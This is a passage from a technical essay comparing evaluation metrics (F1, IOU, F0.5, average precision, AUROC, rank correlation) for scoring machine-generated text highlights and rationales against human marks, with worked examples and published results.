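On the movie reviews, no model clearly beats the baseline. The best one, trained without human marks, had an F1 of 0.322, against about 0.321 for the baseline. That does not prove that the model highlighted nearly everything, since a shorter highlight can reach the same F1 if a larger share of its words are correct.

Some researchers have proposed building the evidence rate into the score. Flach and Kull rescale F1 like this:

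F1 gain = (F1 − p) / ((1 − p) × F1)

A perfect highlight has a gain of 1, and marking everything has a gain of 0.5 at any evidence rate. Model A's gain is 0.504 and Model B's is 0.386, so A is essentially no better than marking everything. The imaginary model's gain is 0.89 on the movie reviews, 0.84 on e-SNLI and 0.60 on the tweets, the reverse of the order of its F1 scores. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) discusses a different adjustment, which recalculates precision and F-beta as if every dataset had the same ratio of positive to negative items. This makes scores from different datasets easier to compare. On a single dataset, neither adjustment changes which of two models has the higher F1, as long as the reference rate is the dataset's own.

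### Intersection over union has the same fault

Intersection over union looks like an alternative to F1. For the two masks as a whole, it is:

IOU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

It counts each true positive once where F1 counts it twice, and the two are linked by a simple formula:

IOU = F1 / (2 − F1)

This follows from writing F1 as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Then 2 − F1 is 2(TP + FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN), and dividing F1 by 2 − F1 gives TP / (TP + FP + FN). Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F\**, recommend this ratio because it is easier to interpret. It is the share of all marked tokens that both the model and the annotators marked. They also point out that the ratio rises whenever F1 rises, so it always leads to the same choice between models.

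IOU therefore rewards over-highlighting just as F1 does. Model A has an IOU of 0.121, marking everything gets 0.120, and Model B gets 0.100. The IOU for marking everything equals the evidence rate, so converting any published F1 to IOU shows whether the model beat that baseline. If the result is no higher than the evidence rate, the model did not.

F1 and IOU rank models the same way only when both are computed from the same counts. *From Formulas to Protocols* (Pang and Zhao, 2026) makes this point about image segmentation, where the items are pixels and F1 is called Dice. Averaging scores over images or documents can change the ranking. Suppose one model has F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two reviews, and another has 0.55 on both. The second model has the higher mean F1, 0.55 against 0.50, but the first has the higher mean IOU, 0.44 against 0.38, because converting F1 to IOU lowers middling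 scores more than high ones.

ERASER's IOU F1, by contrast, matches individual phrases. A highlight that covers a whole review is one very long phrase, and it shares far less than half of its tokens with any phrase that a person marked, so it would match nothing and score zero. Phrase matching has this advantage, but it also gives no credit for finding the right words in scattered pieces.

### What F1 gets right

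F1 does penalize both kinds of error. A model that highlights nothing scores zero, and one that highlights a single correct token in the 12-evidence document has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.154. That low score is reasonable if the aim is to recover the evidence, but a reader might still prefer one correct token to a fully highlighted document, which scores 0.214.

A strong model also gains nothing from over-highlighting. Suppose 12 of a text's 100 tokens are evidence, and a model marks 10 tokens, 8 of them correctly. Its F1 is 0.727, so another token has to be more than 36% likely to be evidence to raise the expected score. Only 4 of the 90 unmarked tokens are evidence, so one picked at random has about a 4% chance. Adding 20 at random would cut the expected F1 to 0.42. Random additions start to lower a model's expected score at an F1 of about 0.13 on the movie reviews and at 0.66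 on the tweets.

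## What F0.5 changes and what it leaves in place

F0.5 gives precision more weight than F1 does, so an extra token has to be more likely to be evidence before it raises the score. Both scores belong to the F-beta family, in which a number called beta sets the balance between precision and recall:

F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

With beta at 1 this is F1, and with beta at 0 it is plain precision. As beta grows, the score approaches recall. The family also has a form that uses only counts:

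F-beta = (1 + beta²)TP / (beta² × evidence tokens + highlighted tokens)

For F0.5, beta² is 0.25, so the score is 1.25TP / (0.25 × evidence tokens + highlighted tokens). The length of the highlight makes up more of the denominator than it does in F1, and a long highlight costs more. These are the scores for the 100-token document with 12 evidence tokens:

| | Highlighted | TP | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
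| Model A | 90 | 11 | 0.216 | 0.148 |
| Model B | 10 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.192 |
| Every token | 100 | 12 | 0.214 | 0.146 |

F0.5 puts B first. A is still barely above the score for marking everything, but that score is now well below B's.

B scores higher than A at any beta below 0.805, not only at 0.5, and A scores higher at any beta above 0.805. That threshold comes from a formula in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) for the beta at which two systems tie. As beta rises from zero, the ranking of a group of systems changes from the one precision gives to the one recall gives, and each pair of systems swaps order at most once. On the leaderboard of a medical imaging competition with 16 entries, Piérard and colleagues counted 44 different rankings as beta rose.

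### What beta means

Researchers often describe F0.5 as giving precision twice the weight of recall. The idea comes from van Rijsbergen, who derived the family in the evaluation chapter of *Information retrieval* (1979). The measure there is called E, and F-beta is 1 − E. (The letter F was an accident, according to a recollection that Christen and colleagues quote: the people who named the measure in 1992 had confused it with a different function in the book.)

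Van Rijsbergen wanted a measure for a user who "attaches ß times as much importance to recall as precision". Importance here means the user's willingness to trade one for the other. A user might give up one point of precision for one more point of recall but refuse to do so again, because extra recall matters less when recall is already high. Beta marks the point at which the user would trade a point of one for a point of the other.

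That point comes from differentiating the formula. A small gain in precision raises the score in proportion to 1/precision², and a small gain in recall raises it in proportion to beta²/recall². The two are equal when:

recall / precision = beta

(The chapter prints this ratio upside down, as precision over recall, but its own formula gives the version above.)

For F0.5, then, a point of precision and a point of recall are worth the same when recall is half of precision. Both fractions have TP on top, so recall divided by precision is just the number of highlighted tokens divided by the number of evidence tokens. The even trade therefore happens when the model highlights half as much text as people did. At any other length, one of the two is worth more. The table shows how many times as much a small gain in precision is worth as an equal gain in recall:

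| Length of highlight compared with the human marks | A quarter | Half | Equal | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| F0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Precision is "twice as important" as recall under F0.5 only when the highlight is about 70% as long as the human marks. It is 2.8 times as important for Model B and 225 times as important for Model A. At any given length, F0.5 makes precision four times as important, relative to recall, as F1 does.

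Christen and colleagues rewrite F-beta as an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, and show that the weights depend on the system's output as well as on beta. In F0.5, recall gets 23% of the weight for Model B but only 3% for Model A. They object that the importance of recall should depend on the task, not on the model being tested, and compare the shifting weights to measuring with an elastic ruler. One of their remedies is to set the thresholds so that every system selects the same number of items. F1 and F0.5 then rank the models identically on a given document, so the choice of beta matters only when models highlight different amounts.

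### A higher bar for each extra token

The reasoning behind the half-F1 rule works for any beta. One more token, with a chance q of being evidence, raises the expected score when:

q > TP / (beta² × evidence tokens + highlighted tokens) = F-beta / (1 + beta²)

Adding a token raises the expected F0.5 only if its chance of being evidence is more than 0.8 times the current score. For F1, the threshold was half the current score. Model B's F0.5 is 0.192, so its threshold is 2/13, or 0.154. A random unmarked token has only a 0.111 chance of being evidence, so adding one lowers the expected score. Adding 20 at random, which raised B's expected F1, would lower its expected F0.5 to 0.160.

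Chzhen (2019) proves in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* that, if the true probabilities are known, the best threshold for F-beta is the highest attainable F-beta divided by 1 + beta². This threshold can be as high as 0.8 for F0.5, but never exceeds 0.5 for F1. It is still low for a weak model. If the model's best attainable F0.5 is 0.30, the threshold is 0.24, and the highlight will include tokens that are up to 76% likely to be irrelevant.

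### Marking everything still pays

F0.5 shrinks the reward for highlighting everything, but does not remove it. A model that marks tokens at random, at an evidence rate of p and a highlight rate of r, has an F0.5 of about:

F0.5 = 1.25pr / (0.25p + r)

With p at 12%, this gives:

| Highlight rate | 5% | 12% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.071 | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.214 |
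| F0.5 | 0.094 | 0.120 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.146 |

Both rows rise all the way to the end. Lipton and colleagues proved for F1 that a model with no information does best by marking every token, and they note that their results extend to other values of beta. But the model gains less under F0.5. Marking everything gives an F0.5 of 1.25p / (1 + 0.25p), which is always less than 25% above the evidence rate p, while F1 can be almost double the evidence rate. In this example the gains are 21% for F0.5 and 79% for F1.

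A model can do slightly better than chance and still score lower than the highlight-everything baseline. If it marks 15 tokens in the 100-token document and 2 are evidence, its precision is 0.133, compared with 0.12 for a random choice. Its F0.5 is 0.139, which is lower than the 0.146 for marking everything.

The evidence rate also affects how strongly F0.5 favors a selective model. The next table compares two imaginary models on the earlier movie reviews and tweets, which have evidence rates of about 7% and 49%. The selective model from before finds 60% of the evidence tokens and wrongly marks 10% of the others. A more generous model finds 90% and wrongly marks 20%.

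| | Reviews, F1 | Reviews, F0.5 | Tweets, F1 | Tweets, F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Generous model | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Every token | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On the tweets, F0.5 separates the selective model from the baseline much more clearly than F1 does, but it still ranks the generous model first. On the reviews, even F1 ranks the selective model first, because the reviews contain far more irrelevant tokens and wrongly marking 20% of them produces many false positives.

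Piérard and colleagues explain this with the quantity beta² × p / (1 − p), where p is the evidence rate. The smaller it is, the closer the ranking is to the one that precision alone would give. It is 0.07 for F1 on the reviews and 0.24 for F0.5 on the tweets. They conclude that no single beta can give the best ranking at every evidence rate. They suggest choosing, for each set of systems, the beta whose ranking is halfway between those of precision and recall, counted in swaps of neighboring systems. For the medical imaging leaderboard, that beta was 0.426. The halfway ranking may not be the one that suits the people who will read the highlights.

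### Very short highlights

F0.5 has its own bias toward short, safe highlights. Suppose a text has ten evidence tokens and a model marks just one token, correctly. Its F1 is 2/11, or 0.18, but its F0.5 is 1.25/3.5, or 0.36. A second model marks ten tokens and gets three right, so it scores 0.30 on both metrics. The second model wins on F1 but would need a fourth correct token to win on F0.5.

It is not obvious which of these highlights a reader should prefer. The single correct word includes no errors but may give little insight into why a review is positive, while the longer highlight mixes three useful words with seven useless ones.

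The bias also affects tuning. After that first correct token, adding another raises expected F0.5 only if it has more than a 29% chance of being evidence, compared with 9% for F1. If the model's next-best token has a 20% chance, tuning for F0.5 would leave the highlight at one word.

This matters most for short texts. In a movie review with 72 evidence tokens, highlighting a single correct token gives an F0.5 of only 0.07. Highlighting ten correct tokens and no incorrect ones gives an F0.5 of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.24. Ten well-chosen words may well be enough for a reader who only wants a justification of the label, and I think F0.5 is the more sensible score for that purpose. It is too high for a reader who wants all the evidence.

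### From grammar correction to rationales

F0.5 seems to have reached rationale scoring through research on correcting the English of language learners. *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition to build systems that find and fix every kind of grammatical error in student essays. The previous year's competition had used F1, but Ng, Wu and colleagues scored the systems with F0.5. They argue that people will accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are highly accurate, and that a wrong correction is worse than none. They support this with a claim about how people use such tools, not with data.

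One worked example is a sentence with three errors. A system that fixes one of them and changes nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. Its F0.5 is 0.71 and its F1 is 0.50.

Rei and Yannakoudakis (2016), in *Compositional Sequence Labeling Models for Error Detection in Learner Writing*, applied F0.5, already used for error correction, to error detection, where a model only labels each token as correct or incorrect. If a word is missing, the incorrect label goes on the token after the gap. Citing earlier work on feedback for learners, they argued that accurate feedback often matters more than coverage. Low recall still reduced F0.5 in their results. The model with the highest precision, 56.5%, found only 8.2% of the incorrect tokens and had the lowest F0.5 of the seven they compared.

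Rei and Yannakoudakis also co-wrote the 2023 rationale study with Bujel and others. Two of its datasets are learners' essays, in which the marked grammatical errors serve as the rationale for a proficiency grade. The study reported F0.5 on these essays and on movie reviews, and used it to expose the model that marked most tokens.

F0.5 has been tested to some extent against human judgement, but only for corrections. Eight judges compared the output of 12 systems from the 2014 competition, and their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.65 with F1 and 0.69 with F0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation peaked at 0.76 with a beta of 0.18 and fell to 0.67 with a beta of 0.1. The system that won the competition on F0.5 came third with the judges. These results favor F0.5 over F1, but only weakly, because with so few systems a small change in the order can move the correlation by several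 hundredths.

Later work gives more reasons for caution. Chollampatt and Ng (2018), in *A Reassessment of Reference-Based Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, call earlier studies of this kind inconclusive, partly because they lacked appropriate significance tests. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction*, cite low agreement between human raters and use an automatic test instead. They found that the competition's standard scorer did poorly at ranking whole sets of corrections. Beta may not be the main problem. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) points out that human rankings come from comparing systems on individual sentences, whereas the usual metrics average a score over all sentences and then sort the systems by it.

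### Do the reasons apply to rationales?

The argument about user acceptance applies fairly well. People read a highlight to save time, and one full of irrelevant words wastes it. Missing a phrase is often harmless too, because a reader who sees two persuasive phrases may not need the third. (Some readers do need it, for example when they have to check all the evidence.)

The other argument, that a wrong correction is worse than a missed one, is harder to apply to highlighted rationales. A wrong correction can put a new error into an essay or teach a student something false, but a wrong highlight leaves the review unchanged, and the reader can usually see that the word is irrelevant and ignore it.

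Another difference is that the competition counted edits, each a separate suggestion that the writer can accept or reject, while rationale metrics count tokens. If the annotator marked only "enchanting" and the model highlights "an enchanting romance", the model has two false positives, although nobody would be misled. F1 is then 0.50 and F0.5 is 0.38. Penalizing false positives more heavily makes sense when they are wrong suggestions, but many false positives in a highlight are just words at the edge of a good phrase.

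F0.5 also may not enforce the organizers' principle. If a false alarm is at least as bad as a miss, a system should flag a token only when it is more likely than not to be right. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues show that one can maximize an F-measure by minimizing a weighted total of false positives and false negatives, but the right weights are not known in advance. For F0.5, the 0.8 rule gives the weights once the best score is known, because an extra token should be flagged only if its chance of being right exceeds 0.8 times that score. This bar reaches 50% only when the best F0.5 is 0.625. Below that score, F0.5 effectively penalizes a miss more than a false alarm, even though it is supposed to favor precision. Rei and Yannakoudakis's best model in their main comparison had an F0.5 of 41.1%, so flagging a word with just a 35% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.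 A developer who considers a false highlight worse than a missed one would do better to calibrate the model's scores and set the threshold above 0.5 than to tune it for F0.5.

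## Scoring the ranking of tokens: mean average precision

F1 and F0.5 score a finished highlight, so they depend on the threshold that produced it. Average precision (AP) scores the order in which a model ranks the tokens, so it uses no threshold. A document's AP is high when its evidence tokens are near the top of the ranking.

### Computing AP

The first step is to sort the tokens by score, highest first. Then go down the list and, at each evidence token, work out the precision so far, which is the share of tokens from the top down to that one that are evidence. AP is the mean of these precisions:

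AP = (sum of the precision at each evidence token's rank) / (number of evidence tokens)

Take the five tokens of "Enchanting, with superb acting", counting the comma, and suppose an annotator marked "Enchanting" and "superb".

| Rank | Token | Score | Evidence | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enchanting | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | acting | 0.6 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | with | 0.4 | no | 1/3 |
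| 4 | superb | 0.3 | yes | 2/4 |
| 5 | , | 0.1 | no | 2/5 |

Only the rows for ranks 1 and 4 count, so AP is (1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. AP is 1 only if every evidence token ranks above every non-evidence token.

Mistakes near the top of the ranking lower AP the most. If "superb" fell from rank 4 to rank 5, AP would drop from 0.75 to 0.70, but if "Enchanting" fell from rank 1 to rank 2, it would drop to 0.50. Matched-length scoring, which highlights as many tokens as the annotator did, can give different rankings the same score. F1 is 0.5 whether the evidence is at ranks 1 and 4 or at ranks 2 and 5, because one of the top two tokens is correct either way. AP is 0.75 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

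Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of average precision (AP) over all documents. Like F1 averaged over documents, it gives a tweet with two evidence tokens as much weight as a review with seventy.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

AP is also a way to measure the area under the precision-recall curve. As the threshold drops one token at a time, each new set of highlighted tokens has a precision and a recall, and plotting precision against recall gives the curve. DeYoung and colleagues used the area under it, the AUPRC, in ERASER for models that output scores.

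Recall rises only when the next token is evidence. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.5 at "Enchanting" and from 0.5 to 1 at "superb". AP multiplies each rise by the precision at that point and adds the results: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This treats the curve as a row of rectangles and AP as their total area.

Some programs instead join the points with straight lines. Precision is 1/3 just before "superb" and 1/2 at it, so the second rectangle becomes a strip with a sloping top and an area of 0.21, and the total is 0.71. The two calculations usually give similar results for long texts, but for short ones they can differ by as much as the scores of two explanation methods do. An AP from one study and an AUPRC from another are therefore not quite the same measurement.

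### AUROC and rare evidence

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also needs no threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of non-evidence tokens that the model highlights. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen evidence token ranks above a randomly chosen non-evidence token. The example has two evidence tokens and three others, which makes six pairs. "Enchanting" ranks above all three of the others and "superb" ranks above only the comma, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

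A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any evidence rate, which makes AUROC easier to interpret than AP. But when evidence is rare, AUROC can be high even if the top-ranked tokens are all irrelevant. For example, in a 1,000-token report with 10 evidence tokens, a model might rank 50 irrelevant tokens first, then all 10 evidence tokens, then the rest. A reader who looked at the top 50 tokens would find no evidence. Each evidence token still ranks above 940 of the 990 irrelevant tokens, so AUROC is 0.95, while AP is only 0.10.

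Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 tokens are evidence and the model ranks 25 irrelevant tokens above them. AUROC is again 0.95, because 5% of the irrelevant tokens still rank too high, but AP is now 0.85. AUROC depends on the share of irrelevant tokens that rank too high, whereas AP depends on the number of those tokens relative to the number of evidence tokens.

One ranking can have a higher AP but a lower AUROC than another. In a five-token text, evidence at ranks 1 and 5 gives an AP of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.50, while evidence at ranks 2 and 3 gives an AP of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.67. AP is the better guide for highlights because people read only the top of the ranking.

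### Why over-highlighting earns nothing

Suppose a model gives the 12 evidence tokens in a 100-token document a score of 0.99 and the other 88 a score of 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, it highlights the whole document and its F1 is 0.214. If all the scores are halved, it highlights nothing and its F1 is 0. AP is 1 in both cases because the order of the tokens is the same.

AP doesn't change if the order of the tokens stays the same. A developer therefore can't raise it by lowering the threshold, and a model with no information can't raise it by marking more text, as it can with F1 and even F0.5. A weak model has to rank evidence higher to improve its AP.

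For the same reason, AP cannot detect over-highlighting. The model in this example has a perfect AP, but a product that used it with a threshold of 0.5 would highlight the whole page.

### What a random ranking scores

In short texts, random scores have an expected AP well above the evidence rate, which is the precision of a random highlight. For example, if a text has ten tokens and one is evidence, AP is 1 divided by that token's rank. All ten ranks are equally likely, so the expected AP is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. This average is 0.29, almost three times the evidence rate of 0.1.

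The general formula follows from looking at one evidence token at rank k. The token itself counts toward the precision at that rank. Each of the k − 1 tokens above it is evidence with probability e, where

e = (evidence tokens − 1) / (all tokens − 1)

Its expected precision is therefore (1 + (k − 1)e) / k, which equals e + (1 − e)/k. Averaging over all n possible ranks gives:

Expected AP = e + (1 − e) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

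The second part is the bonus from each evidence token counting itself, and it shrinks as texts get longer. With an evidence rate of 10%:

| Tokens in the text | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected AP of a random ranking | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

For the five-token example, the formula gives an expected AP of 0.59 for a random order, so an AP of 0.75 is only 0.16 above chance. The worst possible order, with the evidence at ranks 4 and 5, still has an AP of 0.33.

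Published figures fit the formula well. Atanasova and colleagues measured the MAP of random scores on the three datasets whose evidence rates differ widely. The third column below shows the formula's result for each dataset's average text and rationale lengths.

| | Evidence rate | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.079 |
| e-SNLI | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.297 |
| Tweet sentiment | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.573 |

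The measured values are slightly higher, probably because individual texts vary around the averages.

An AP or AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the result for random scores, which DeYoung and colleagues also reported. On the medical trial reports, attention weights had an AUPRC of 0.506 and random scores had 0.014. On the commonsense questions, attention weights had 0.606 and random scores had 0.594. So attention did much better than chance on the trial reports and barely better on the commonsense questions, even though its AUPRC was higher on the questions. On FEVER, attention (0.235) and gradients (0.232) both did slightly worse than random scores (0.244).

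The random score also explains why figures for the "same" dataset can differ so much. On movie reviews, it is 0.259 in ERASER but 0.079 in Atanasova and colleagues' study. Much of this difference probably comes from the human marks, because ERASER's test reviews are marked exhaustively, while the other study used the original marks, which cover far less of the text.

### Tied scores

AP requires the tokens to be in order, but models often give many tokens the same score. A classifier trained to output probabilities may give most tokens in a document a score of 0.99, especially if the scores are saved to two decimal places. Other methods give most tokens a score of exactly zero.

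In the extreme case, every token in the 100-token document scores 0.99, and 12 of them are evidence. The model has ranked nothing. Its AP depends on how the program treats ties:

- If the program keeps tied tokens in text order, AP can be anything from 0.07, with the evidence at the end of the document, to 1, with the evidence at the start.
- If it breaks ties at random, AP averages 0.16.
- If it adds all tied tokens in a single step, there is one highlight, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.12, so AP is 0.12.
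- If it measures the area with straight lines, it joins that point to the curve's usual starting point, where recall is 0 and precision is 1, and the area is 0.56.

The last figure would be higher than the scores of many real rankings. Breaking ties by text order is also risky, because if annotators tend to mark the opening of a text, a model that gives every token the same score does well only because of how the documents are laid out.

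The single-step rule is the safest of the four because it gives an uninformative model an AP exactly equal to the evidence rate, and the result is the same every time. It also allows a rough comparison of plain masks, which can be treated as scores of 1 and 0. Model A, which highlighted 90 tokens, gets an AP of 0.122, and Model B, which highlighted 10, gets 0.133. B ranks first, as it does under F0.5, but both scores are close to the 0.12 a model would get by marking every token. For models that produce scores, researchers can avoid many ties by ranking the raw values before any rounding or conversion to probabilities.

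### Documents without evidence

MAP usually leaves out documents that have no evidence tokens, so a model can highlight anything it likes in them at no cost.

Suppose an annotator marked one word in a social media post, and the model gives that word 0.6 and every other word less. A second post is harmless and has no marked words, but the model gives four of its words 0.9. MAP is 1, since only the first post counts. But any threshold low enough to highlight the marked word in the first post also highlights those four words in the second.

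One remedy is to put the tokens from all documents into a single ranking and compute one AP. In this case the evidence word comes fifth, behind the four false alarms, and the pooled AP is 0.2. But pooling requires scores to be comparable across documents, which they aren't when a method divides each score by the text's total. It also lets long documents dominate the result. For a dataset like HateXplain, where the normal posts have no marked evidence, it seems simplest to report MAP for the posts with evidence and, separately, how much the model highlights in the others.

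### Good rankings with bad thresholds

In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, Rei and Søgaard (2018) used MAP because some of their methods had no natural threshold. They trained networks to label whole sentences, for example as containing a grammatical error, without any word-level labels. They then tried to work out from the network which words were responsible. They considered MAP fairer than F1 to a system that needs only a different threshold.

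One method scored each word by the size of its gradient. Gradient sizes vary with the length of the sentence and the strength of the prediction, so no fixed threshold suits every sentence. Rei and Søgaard instead marked the words whose gradient was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the sentence's average. If all the gradients in a sentence were similar, the method marked no words.

A simpler baseline, which used no network, scored each word by how often the word and the two- and three-word phrases around it appeared in sentences with an error, compared with how often they appeared overall. The table shows the results on essays by learners of English. The F0.5 column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

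| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.144 | 0.864 | 0.246 | 0.17 | 0.378 |
| Gradients, standard network | 0.295 | 0.161 | 0.208 | 0.25 | 0.461 |
| Gradients, attention network | 0.276 | 0.178 | 0.217 | 0.25 | 0.445 |

The baseline has the highest F1 of the three methods but the lowest F0.5. It also has the lowest MAP, which means it ranked the words worst. Its F1 was high because its highlights were long. Dividing recall by precision shows that it marked six times as many words as the annotators did, while the gradient methods marked a little over half as many as the annotators.

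The same baseline had the opposite problem on a second task, finding words such as "whether" that express uncertainty in scientific writing. Its MAP was 0.818, but its F1 was only 0.266, with a precision of 0.159. It usually ranked these words near the top within a sentence, but it marked about five times as many words as it should have.

A better threshold might fix this, but the MAP can't show whether it would. Rei and Søgaard cite a count that found expressions of uncertainty in only 19.44% of sentences in a set of biomedical papers. If MAP leaves out the other sentences, as is usual, a model can get a perfect score by ranking words correctly within each uncertain sentence, even if it scores words in the other sentences higher. No single threshold would then separate the uncertainty words from the rest. Anyone who plans to show highlights to users needs a metric for the mask as well as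 one for the ranking.

### Comparing explanation methods by MAP

The study by Atanasova and colleagues makes the fullest use of MAP for this purpose. It covers three datasets (the movie reviews, e-SNLI and the tweets) and three kinds of classifier: BERT, which is a Transformer; a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short windows of words; and an LSTM, which reads a text in sequence. For each combination of dataset and classifier, they trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the results.

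Atanasova and colleagues scored the tokens with six explanation methods: LIME, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and three based on gradients. A gradient method gives several hundred numbers for each token, one for each number in the token's internal representation. To combine these into one score, they tried the mean and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. They then computed AP against the human marks. They always explained the correct label, even when the classifier had chosen another one. This makes sense because the annotators were also justifying the correct label, but for texts the classifier got wrong, the MAP does not evaluate an explanation of the model's actual decision.

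The choice between mean and norm mattered more than the choice between gradient methods. With BERT on e-SNLI, multiplying the gradient by the input gave a MAP of 0.624 with the norm and 0.356 with the mean, against 0.297 for random scores. The three gradient methods were within 0.01 of one another with the norm. Shapley value sampling reached 0.511, occlusion 0.537 and LIME 0.465. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does worse because averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. Positive and negative values also cancel in a mean.

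They also ran every method on untrained networks with random weights. The next table shows the MAP of input times gradient, with the norm, before and after training.

| | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.254 | 0.079 | 0.499 |
| BERT, trained | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| CNN, untrained | 0.280 | 0.093 | 0.501 |
| CNN, trained | 0.580 | 0.113 | 0.774 |
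| LSTM, untrained | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.544 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.511 | 0.110 | 0.697 |

The trained LSTM's MAP of 0.110 on the movie reviews is well above the 0.079 for random scores, but the untrained LSTM gets 0.107. Almost all of the apparent agreement with people was therefore present before training, as was over 40% of the LSTM's advantage over random scores on e-SNLI. One possible reason is that an LSTM may respond more strongly to some positions in a text whatever the words are, and human marks are also spread unevenly. For neutral pairs in e-SNLI, for instance, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. An untrained network is a more demanding baseline than random scores when its MAP is higher.

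The three BERT results are also hard to compare with one another. The tweets have the highest MAP, 0.774, but that is only 1.35 times the random score, while the 0.193 on the movie reviews is 2.4 times the random score. Another way to adjust for chance is to calculate how much of the distance from the random score to a perfect score the method covers, which is 47% on both the tweets and e-SNLI but only 12% on the reviews. The reviews rank first by the ratio and last by the distance covered, so neither is a safe way to rank the datasets. Comparisons between methods on a single dataset do not have this problem.

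Atanasova and colleagues write that BERT's MAP was always higher than that of the other two networks, and take this as a sign that better classifiers agree more with people. Their detailed results only partly support this. On the tweets, the CNN reached a MAP of 0.816 with plain gradients, above BERT's best of 0.774, even though BERT classified better (a classification F1 of 0.781 against 0.730). On e-SNLI, as they point out, the LSTM classified slightly better than the CNN but had a lower MAP. Three kinds of network are also too few to establish a correlation.

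They measured faithfulness separately, by hiding the highest-scoring words and tracking how quickly the classifier's performance fell. Methods that agreed more with people were not always more faithful. For BERT on e-SNLI, occlusion had a higher MAP than LIME (0.537 against 0.465), but hiding LIME's top words reduced performance more.

### Spans and rankings in Mu-SHROOM

A 2025 competition called Mu-SHROOM scored both masks and rankings. It drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams, who had to find hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported passages, in text that language models had written in 14 languages. The human marks show which parts of a text are wrong, whereas a rationale shows the evidence for a label, but the scoring problem is much the same.

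Teams submitted the passages they considered hallucinated, along with a probability for every character. The passages were scored by intersection over union, and the probabilities by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the probabilities rank the characters with how the annotators' marks rank them. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Unlike AP, it can use graded human marks, which suits a task on which annotators often disagreed, and it gives no special weight to the top of the ranking.

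A system could do noticeably better on one score than on the other. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) trained a relative of BERT on 400 examples that they had generated with ChatGPT. In the English part of the competition, it ranked 42nd for overlap, with a score of 0.032, and 24th for correlation, with a score of 0.422.

Bala and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of finding exact boundaries. A badly placed threshold could also cause it, and they did not test which explanation was right. They report a precision of 0.49, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.43 at the end of training. This F1 is lower than both the precision and the recall, so it must be an average of several F1 scores. A single F1 of 0.43 would correspond to an overlap of about 0.27, more than eight times the competition result, which suggests that the two evaluations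 used different texts or counted different things.

As with rationales, a system that marks every character has an overlap equal to the share of the text that annotators marked. It would have scored above 0.032 if the annotators had marked more than about 3% of a typical English answer. Because this system gives every character the same probability, it doesn't rank them, and its rank correlation is undefined. A scorer has to assign a value by convention, and 0 is the natural choice, so marking everything earns no credit on rank correlation, though it can on overlap.

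## Two experiments in which the ranking depends on the metric

In 2023, Bujel and colleagues published precision, recall, F1, F0.5 and MAP for the same set of highlights, and the order of the systems changes with the metric. On essays by learners of English, the system with the highest F1 had the lowest precision, slightly below that of random marking. A 2021 study by three of the same researchers did not report F0.5, but it can be calculated from the precision and recall they reported, and the order changes there too.

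### Learning to highlight without marked words

The systems in the 2023 study were trained only on document labels, not on the words people had marked, although the share of marked words helped determine some of their settings.

The BEA 2019 dataset contains essays from an online writing site. The task was to tell beginners from advanced learners, with the marked grammatical errors as evidence. FCE, a set of exam essays, has the same kind of label and marks, with each candidate's two essays joined into one document. The other two datasets are made from Zaidan and colleagues' movie reviews, one keeping only the marks on positive reviews and the other only those on negative reviews. The test sets are small, with 200 documents for BEA, 66 for FCE and 300 for each version of the reviews. Each result is the mean of three training runs.

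Three of the systems use soft attention, a small layer on top of a language model that gives every token a score between 0 and 1. The classifier then labels the document using a weighted average of the token representations, in which high-scoring tokens count more. These systems highlight any token that scores above 0.5.

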